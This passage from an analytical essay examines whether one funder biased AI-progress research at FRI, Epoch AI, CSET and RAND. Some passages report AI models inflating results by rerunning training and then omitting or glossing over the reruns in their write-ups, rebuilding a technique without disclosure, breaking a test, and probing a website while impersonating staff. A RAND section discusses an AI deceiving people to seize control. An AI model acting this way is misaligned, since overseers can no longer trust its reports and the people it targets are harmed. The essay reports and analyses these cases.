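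The AI models gave higher estimates than the experts at every date, though individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent for 2050. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. That test uses questions that resolve soon, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how the models' performance declines on less traditional questions. The models have also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so they aren't an independent check on those people's views.

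### How the panel's own forecasts have done

In LEAP's first 18 months, AI has overtaken several of its forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved 3. In Wave 8 the experts expected that by December 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey ended.

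In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, one of the more optimistic panellists, had predicted that AI would not score 97 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, until 2030. It had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

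Members of the public made the same mistake in LEAP as the tournament's superforecasters, and it's hard to see why they would have known or cared what a grantmaker wanted. This counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that the superforecasters had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear.

Cautious forecasts about AI's effect on the economy have held up so far, unlike those about its capabilities, which have mostly failed. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public all expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. But the median forecast in each group was annual growth of 2.5 per cent, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast.

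### Publicity for the results

The institute's summaries have sometimes made its findings look more dramatic than the full reports do. The post on Wave 9 gives the catastrophe estimates for slow and rapid progress but omits the experts' overall estimate of 5 per cent. In February 2026 the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating the human benchmark on ForecastBench was 2028, two years before the experts'. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them had also explained why such a win would mean little. Among their reasons were that the test favours machines on data-heavy subjects such as weather and finance, and that it scores so many systems that one may win by luck. The summary left out these doubts, which were in the full report. Good Judgment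 sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in defending them, but its account of the omission is specific enough to check.

A critic could see a lean towards alarm in such choices, and a funder's preferences might affect publicity even if every forecast is honest. But the examples are few, and the Forecasting Research Institute also publicises good news. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the Wave 10 survey on AI's benefits, conducted in June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

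## Epoch AI's analyses of AI trends

Epoch AI measures many of the trends that forecasters have to guess at, including how much computing power companies use to train models, what AI costs and how well it does on tests. It sometimes extends those trends into the future. Defenders of Open Philanthropy cite Epoch because some of its results tempered claims of rapid progress and Open Philanthropy kept renewing its grants. But Epoch has also published some of the strongest evidence that AI is advancing quickly.

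### Who pays for the research

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, between June 2022 and October 2026, totalling $47.8 million. Nearly half of that, $22.7 million, came in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has announced $68 million over three years, and the October sum is almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. Most of the money was general support, but some grants had a stated purpose, such as $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

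The other donations with a stated sum come to $2.2 million, so one funder provided about 96 per cent of the listed total. Epoch also earns money from contracts, whose value it doesn't publish. OpenAI worked with it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and hired it again in 2026 to audit the data. Google DeepMind commissioned a joint report and several evaluations. The list also includes xAI, Anthropic, the investment firm Bridgewater and the EU's AI Office.

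Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains will give it more to spend if AI turns out to matter most. An older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page lists these holdings under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current version mentions them in its FAQ.

Epoch's promises about independence are fairly modest. One of the six questions it asks itself before taking on a partner is whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It says it wants to be able to state what it believes regardless of who funded the research, and it commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. It makes no policy recommendations, and some of its advice to governments stays confidential. Epoch makes its data freely available, so outsiders can check much of its research, though not its contracts.

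Most of these interests favour findings of fast progress. The main donor thinks that AI may soon transform the world, the companies sell AI, and AI stocks tend to rise when investors expect AI to succeed. Results that temper expectations are therefore unwelcome to nearly everyone who pays Epoch, so their publication is decent evidence that Epoch publishes what it finds. A result that shows fast progress is weaker evidence of independence, since Epoch would publish it whether its researchers were independent or eager to please.

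### Tests that AI models failed

If AI could do AI research by itself, progress might speed up dramatically, as in Davidson's takeoff model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how close that is. Owen and Bye asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent something as good as SDPO, a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

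The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the model's own method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15 per cent of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent on a generous count. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

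Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, so random variation could look like progress. If five runs vary randomly around the same average, the best will typically be more than one standard deviation above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

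Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

SDPO is a demanding standard, though, because it worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and plenty of human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing comparable. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count their failures as well. The result also comes from a single task, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

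The result is also compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, because a system that cannot complete a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. Owen and Bye claimed only two months ago that AI was far from automating AI research, but they also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

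Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on real office tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result dates from mid-November and applies to one small research organisation, but it's a good reason not to assume that a model with high test scores can do a job.

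Another tempering result was out of date within months. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from their mistakes by having them repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch found little evidence that they did. By October, GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" the test, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models then became the first to improve substantially over ten games. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that the gap with human players had nearly closed.

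As far as anyone knows, the July finding was accurate for the models available then, and Epoch had said it would use the test to detect a change. But anyone who still cited the finding in December as evidence of slow progress would be wrong.

### How much better Mythos was at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that it would give the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own systems. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw), two skills that the debate had treated as one.

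Epoch combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The sceptics had reason to see the two models as similar, because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

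The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it (3.6 times as many) in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and 3.6 times as much searching with an equally good tool could produce the May increase.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggested that earlier AI was already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos also found one minor flaw in curl, a program library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype. It considered the gain in finding flaws unclear, but concluded that Mythos gave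 fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

The review therefore confirmed half of Anthropic's claim and tempered the other half. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and also found an improvement, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

Later evidence has not settled a question Epoch left open, whether AI is finding more flaws because of a better model or a bigger budget. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. (Epoch's July newsletter gives about 1,500.) AI therefore seems to be finding flaws on a very large scale, but the count can't separate the two explanations. Giving Mythos and an older model the same budget to search the same code would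 separate them.

Epoch warned in June that if such models became widely available, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares Epoch's June and September polls and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. However, three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies.

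Epoch's next experiment on the subject was much less reassuring. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that hadn't yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

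### Computing power, text and the path to 2030

Epoch's best-known result is about the computing power used to train the most advanced models. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Edu Roldán estimated that this computing power was growing four- to fivefold a year. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the host asked whether any other sizeable part of the economy had inputs growing that fast, and Sevilla could not think of an example.

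Epoch AI now estimates that computing power for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. These differences compound, so after five years fourfold growth multiplies computing power by about 1,000, fivefold growth by about 3,100 and sixfold growth by about 7,800.

Such growth may not last, because an input it depends on could run out. Epoch's researchers raised this possibility early, and in 2024 they estimated that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on roughly all public human-written text at some point between 2026 and 2032. The estimate tempers expectations of continued growth, but it concerns only training data, and the period it covers has only just begun.

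Epoch later took a more optimistic view of the ingredients as a whole. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, it extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and looked for obstacles to each. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the study found that each obstacle was likely to be surmountable. Epoch then projected the effects of this growth on software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Both results can be right, since developers who use up the public text may find other data to train on.

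An AI company commissioned one of Epoch's most bullish studies, and had its own reasons to welcome the conclusion that growth could continue. A critic who accuses Open Philanthropy of funding alarmism would be wrong to count this study as a product of its money, although its general support helped build Epoch.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that power will double every year. A share of 1 per cent would reach 100 per cent in less than seven years. Before then, growth in training would have to slow or growth in chips would have to speed up. Researchers at CSET had also forecast this kind of limit.

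Raw computing power is a poor measure of how many AI agents the world can run, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. By a measure that includes both, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart reports another Epoch estimate, that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million of the most advanced agents at once. Working nonstop, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The estimate doesn't cover demand for the agents, which Epoch treats as an open question.

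Some of the most sceptical arguments Epoch has published are not its official position. In 2023 two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviewed the case that AI would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered this plausible but thought high confidence was unwarranted. In 2025 Erdil argued for timelines of several decades in Gradient Updates, an Epoch newsletter that presents the views of individual authors. That year Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Matthew Barnett left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

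A more recent Gradient Update, by JS Denain and Anson Ho, challenges predictions that automated research will soon lead to nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. They argue that these predictions often rely only on AI becoming more capable and ignore how hard the machines are to build. They don't dispute that AI is improving quickly. Their argument supports longer timelines for what AI might do to the physical world, but has little bearing on when the AI itself arrives.

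### Falling prices and record scores

Epoch's finding on prices is one of its most striking. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. The average fall was 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves 53 per cent of the price. Over four quarters that leaves

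$$0.53^4 \approx 0.079$$

or about a thirteenth. They calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries.

Prices fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, by 7- to 10-fold. They also fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

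Epoch's main example shows a faster price drop than the overall trend. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, a newer model could do it for four hundredths of a cent. That is a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, which is about six times the average rate.

The 13-fold figure looks very bullish compared with batteries, but it is near the bottom of the range in Epoch's list of its key findings, which runs from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Readers raised two sensible objections. One suspected that part of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, with investors covering the difference. Another argued that the cost of finished, reliable work, including retries and human checking, has probably fallen much more slowly. Roodman and Bye accept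 that test scores are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in practice, and their evidence from more than three years ago is coarser.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 40 tests into one score. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, and Bogaart and colleagues note that this was more than expected from the earlier trend. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months' progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its 2023 release, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

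The index also reaches people who never read Epoch's reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based part of a talk on its graph and argued that AI systems "are likely to get better a lot faster than people expect". Epoch did not control how Clark used its data, but his talk is relevant to the accusation of alarmism, which is partly about publicity.

The index record came out in the same month as Hong's finding that the top two models could not meet an employee's standard. The two results are consistent because the record is about how fast models are improving, while Hong's finding is about the level they have reached. Most of Epoch's tempering results are also about what AI can't yet do, and they don't contradict the speed at which it is getting closer.

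### Sorting a sample of the output

Epoch AI published 36 data insights and 37 Gradient Updates in 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). That is enough for anyone to find five that support whichever view they prefer, including some readers' view that Epoch's work tends to deflate claims about AI.

A small test is to compare each data insight on Epoch's list from 1 October to 3 December 2026 with an earlier claim or a related figure. An insight counts as "faster" if it shows more ability or steeper growth than the comparison, "slower" if it shows less ability, weaker growth or a smaller effect on the world, and "neither" if it doesn't bear on speed.

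| Data insight | Compared with | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise images from recent AI models 54% of the time | 71% for early Midjourney models | Faster |
| Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year | 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity | Faster |
| Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year at OpenAI | Faster |
| The computing power of Broadcom's chip shipments doubled in a quarter | New capacity worldwide, which doubles every nine months | Faster |
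| 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model | A slightly higher share for specialised AI tools | Neither |
| New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year | The surge of 2023 | Slower |
| Freely available models are 6 to 7 months behind at hacking | No earlier figure | Neither |
| American adults report no detectable rise in cyber incidents | Epoch's June warning about attacks | Slower |
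| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is doubling about every month | OpenAI's total spending on computing, which grows 3-fold a year | Faster |

Five of the nine data insights in the sample are faster, two are slower and two are neither. Based on this sample, "deflationary" is the wrong word for Epoch's data insights. Ou's result on the board game, which is not in the sample, would be a sixth in the faster group.

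The count depends on what each trend is compared with. New computing capacity is classed as "slower" because it is compared with 2023, but it would be "faster" compared with the old rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The Anthropic result compares one company with another, so a strict reader might class it as "neither". The count also covers only nine insights. If the seven classed as "faster" or "slower" were a random sample, the true share of slower ones could be anything from about 4 to 71 per cent, so Epoch's output over a longer period might still be evenly balanced.

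Bias from Open Philanthropy's funding would produce a lean towards "faster", but so would honest measurement in a year when AI overtook the forecasts of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch's measurements of faster algorithms also helped to explain why the funder's own 2020 report had put transformative AI too late. To show bias, a critic would need to find that Epoch's numbers are higher than other people's measurements of the same things. On Mythos, where an outside check exists, Epoch was if anything more cautious than Anthropic, since it doubted part of the improvement the company had claimed.

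Epoch's longer reports give a different impression from its data insights. None of the five reports listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from 4 to 17 November mainly argues that AI is moving faster than people thought. Hong's report on office work tempers the capability scores. Two others explain new ways of measuring, and a fourth estimates that a large Huawei data centre in China has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The fifth describes how AI agents in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

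## Security research at CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy also funds much policy research in which catastrophe from AI is a side issue or doesn't come up. Much of it comes from two think tanks that advise the US government, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the much older and larger RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy's defenders can cite this research as a sign that grantees set their own agendas. They can also cite a CSET paper that predicted a slowdown in the growth of computing power, and a RAND experiment in which language models gave no measurable help to people planning biological attacks. Open Philanthropy is closely connected to CSET's work and much more loosely to RAND's.

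### A think tank the funder helped to start

CSET exists because of a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. The grant was $55 million over five years, which was large by the funder's standards at the time. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million, slightly more than the $97 million that Politico reported.

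Other donors gave far less. The largest other grant with a published sum is $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation for research on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*). CSET has also thanked Georgetown and a network of universities that promotes public-interest technology. By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports on subjects such as the supply of computer chips, visas and training for AI researchers, China's technology policy, disinformation, and military uses of AI.

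Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials cared too much about keeping ahead of rivals and too little about accidents and arms races, and it hoped good advisers would correct this. Its case for the grant also relied heavily on CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who was respected in defence and intelligence and whom it considered "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". Open Philanthropy was therefore open about choosing a grantee partly for its director's attention to risk. CSET's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

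The same page is evidence against the view that the funder simply wanted alarm. Among its reservations about the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that heavy government involvement in AI, and regulation especially, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and it worried that CSET might attract regulators' attention too soon. It also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in 2021 for a post in the Biden White House, and the $38.92 million followed that August, so the funder's support evidently didn't depend on having one like-minded director in charge.

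### A forecast that computing power would run into limits

CSET's best-known contribution to the debate about AI progress is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). In 2018, OpenAI researchers had found that the computing power used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser asked how long this growth could last.

They measured computing power in petaFLOPS-days. One is what a computer doing a thousand trillion calculations a second gets through in a day, and a standard laptop would need about a year to match it. At the prices Google charged for its AI chips, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. GPT-3 had needed about 3,600 of them, or $1.65 million if the chips ran perfectly, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic. The trend called for a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end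 of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. After that the sums soon become absurd:

| Date on the trend | Cost of training one model | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
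| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The whole output of the US economy |

Cheaper chips would have delayed the June 2026 date only slightly. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move back by five months, and if it doubled every two years, by 11 months. Because the cost doubles every 3.4 months, halving prices delays the date by only 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. If the trend continued, a single model at the end of 2025 would need every chip in the world's data centres for three years. They acknowledged that the 35 million figure was rough, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. They also noted that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in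 2021, needed 280 chips to hold a single copy. The more chips have to exchange results, the more time they lose to congestion.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had, since GPT-3 was well below it. Computing power would keep growing, but more slowly, and progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms and more specialised applications. They advised the government to spend more on attracting and training researchers, and not to treat computing power as the main way to support them.

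The trend did break. If it had continued to the end of 2025, a training run would have cost about $8 trillion, while Cotra's projection of $1 billion by 2025 turned out to be close. But the break was easy to predict, because a cost can't keep growing at a rate that would soon make it exceed the whole economy. The 3.4-month doubling time also overstated the earlier growth. Epoch AI's *Projecting Compute Trends* cites a larger set of models, in which computing power had doubled every six months since deep learning took off. Epoch agreed that such growth couldn't last for many years, but the slower rate could continue for much longer. If the cost started at $4.6 million in 2020 and doubled every six months, with no fall in prices, a training run would not cost as much as the US economy until about 2031.

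Predicting what would happen next was harder, and Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about computing power. On Epoch's estimate of fivefold growth a year, training runs became about 3,100 times larger in five years. That was slower than the old trend, which would have made them about 205,000 times larger, but it was far from the shift towards efficiency "rather than massive increases in compute usage" that Lohn and Musser expected. Algorithms also improved faster than they had assumed. Their main example, from image recognition, works out at a 1.7-fold improvement a year, while the later measurement that showed why Cotra's dates were late was about threefold.

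CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, which announced a talk by Musser, repeated the argument that growth was slowing. It cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that most were limited more by a shortage of talent than of computing power, and concluded that computing power "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". That conclusion was inconvenient for people worried about catastrophe, many of whom want governments to control dangerous AI through the chips it needs.

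The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank with grants from Open Philanthropy, reached a much more bullish conclusion. CNAS (2024) projected that computing power for training, after allowing for better algorithms, could reach about a million times what GPT-4 used, apparently within the expected limits of cost and hardware. If Open Philanthropy had enforced one answer, its grantees would not have reached both conclusions.

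Even so, *AI and Compute* is only modest evidence against the charge of alarmism. It reports slower progress but doesn't estimate the risk from AI or the date of transformative AI. It also didn't contradict Open Philanthropy much, because Cotra's report had already assumed that spending on training would grow more slowly after 2025. And Open Philanthropy may not have paid for all of it. Lohn and Musser worked in the cybersecurity project that the Hewlett Foundation supported, and their paper names no funder. Hewlett's two-year grant ended around the time they finished, so either or both donors could have paid their salaries.

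### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

RAND depends on the funder far less than CSET does, and would still be one of the largest think tanks in the world without the funder's money. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, most of it from American government agencies. Contributions and foundations together provided 19 per cent, and Coefficient Giving is one of many donors listed.

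Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. It gave $10.5 million that October for similar purposes, a graduate school and a centre for China studies. It also made a biosecurity gift, which Politico put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy at $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of $6 million. Matheny, who had become RAND's chief executive, decided how to spend all four gifts. Open Philanthropy had earlier backed him at CSET.

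In the most relevant RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four randomly chosen teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Three extra teams with a different mix of skills also used a model. Experts in biology and security then scored how workable each plan was. The plans made with a language model were not significantly more or less workable than the others.

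The null result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, because the experiment had so few teams. With four teams on one side and eight on the other, a model would have to raise the average score by nearly two standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The typical team with a model would then outscore 97 or 98 of every 100 teams without one. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the teams' skills had probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted future experiments to use more people.

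The result also applies only to models from the summer of 2023. A year later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that newer models were already dangerous in this respect. It used a different method, so the change in conclusion may come from better models, different standards of evidence, or both. A defender who cites the 2024 experiment as reassuring should also cite the 2025 paper.

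It is uncertain whether Open Philanthropy paid for the experiment. The funding statement credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming the supporters. Open Philanthropy was a RAND supporter, and it had given money for biosecurity research and left Matheny free to use it. The study also belonged to a portfolio run by Jeff Alstott, whose licensing proposal had circulated in Congress. Open Philanthropy's money plausibly helped, but a list of low-risk findings it funded should mark this one as probable at best.

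The response to the experiment suggests that people around the funder did not want to bury its finding. Alstott had testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially in biology, and Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A few months later, the portfolio that Alstott oversaw produced a result that pointed the other way, though it reached fewer senators than the testimony had. Mouton and colleagues noted that their finding resembled a remark by Deborah Raji, one of the funder's main critics, that people could already find such material with Google. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared the study because its writer had helped to spread earlier, more worrying claims and thought it important to "boost this negative result".

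### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 three RAND researchers published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He names no donor. The study is an obvious candidate for Open Philanthropy's defenders to cite, but they shouldn't count it as a finding the funder paid for unless its money can be traced to the project.

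Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that the other two could in principle kill everyone, but only with immense effort and never by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need to adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI able to do all four. He opposed halting AI development but supported investment in AI safety.

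Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could succeed, without estimating how likely it was to try, and deliberately gave no probability. Their answer, "very hard" but possible, is compatible with both the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and a much higher figure. Newspaper readers might still take this as a low-risk finding, and the article's tone encourages them to.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000. An AI that had taken control in this way could kill the survivors later, by any means and at any speed. This is a good objection to treating the study as an estimate of existential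 risk, which also covers a permanent loss of control. It is weaker against the study's narrower question, because it leaves unexplained why an AI would want the survivors dead and how it would reach the people who had fled.

### What reports on other subjects can show

CSET's spokeswoman told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Its reports on visas, chips and China are not evidence for this claim, even though they don't focus on extinction, because Open Philanthropy funded CSET to work on such subjects. The 2019 grant was for a think tank on technology and national security, with AI as its first subject, and Open Philanthropy expected it to assess foreign technology and brief officials. The reports show that CSET did what it had proposed to do.

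Critics argue that years of useful, conventional reports like these give a think tank standing in Washington, which its staff then use to promote policies against extreme risks. Some evidence supports this. One of CSET's stated goals was to train people for key policy roles, and the funder valued Matheny for his credibility with officials. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded him at CSET, testified alongside Alstott in September 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. By then Matheny was recommending to Congress that advanced AI be licensed, although his former funder had worried in 2019 about regulating too early.

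But every think tank hopes that good research will make officials listen, including those whose donors want less regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared the funder's network to the one built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which he thought followed "the same playbook". The critics also assume that the conventional work was a means to an end, which one director's career can't establish. It would help to count how much of CSET's work deals with catastrophic risk. If one in twenty of its reports did, but half of its testimony and private briefings did, the think tank would be using its standing much as the critics suspect. If the proportions were similar, officials would be getting roughly the same mix of topics that CSET publishes.

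Only reports that address AI risk or the speed of AI progress can help show whether a funder biased its grantees' work, and *AI and Compute* is one of the few that clearly address either subject. A CSET study of visas for engineers, for example, would be about equally likely whether the funder pushed its grantees towards alarm or left them alone, so even a hundred such studies would not change the odds of bias.

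Conventional research is more relevant to the complaint that the funder pays for the wrong questions, but less so than its defenders might hope. CSET's work on disinformation partly addresses Raji's concern that lawmakers should attend to present harms. Its work on chips, military AI and competition with China mostly doesn't, because those are present-day worries for security officials rather than for Raji.

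## Philosophers, economists and surveys funded by the same donor

Open Philanthropy's money also reached academics who study the danger from AI directly, including survey researchers and philosophers. The best-documented case is a survey of AI researchers that names Open Philanthropy in its funding statement. Fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy supported, wrote two reassuring philosophy papers. Defenders who want to cite work from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute or from MIT would first have to show that Open Philanthropy helped pay for it.

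### The survey of AI researchers

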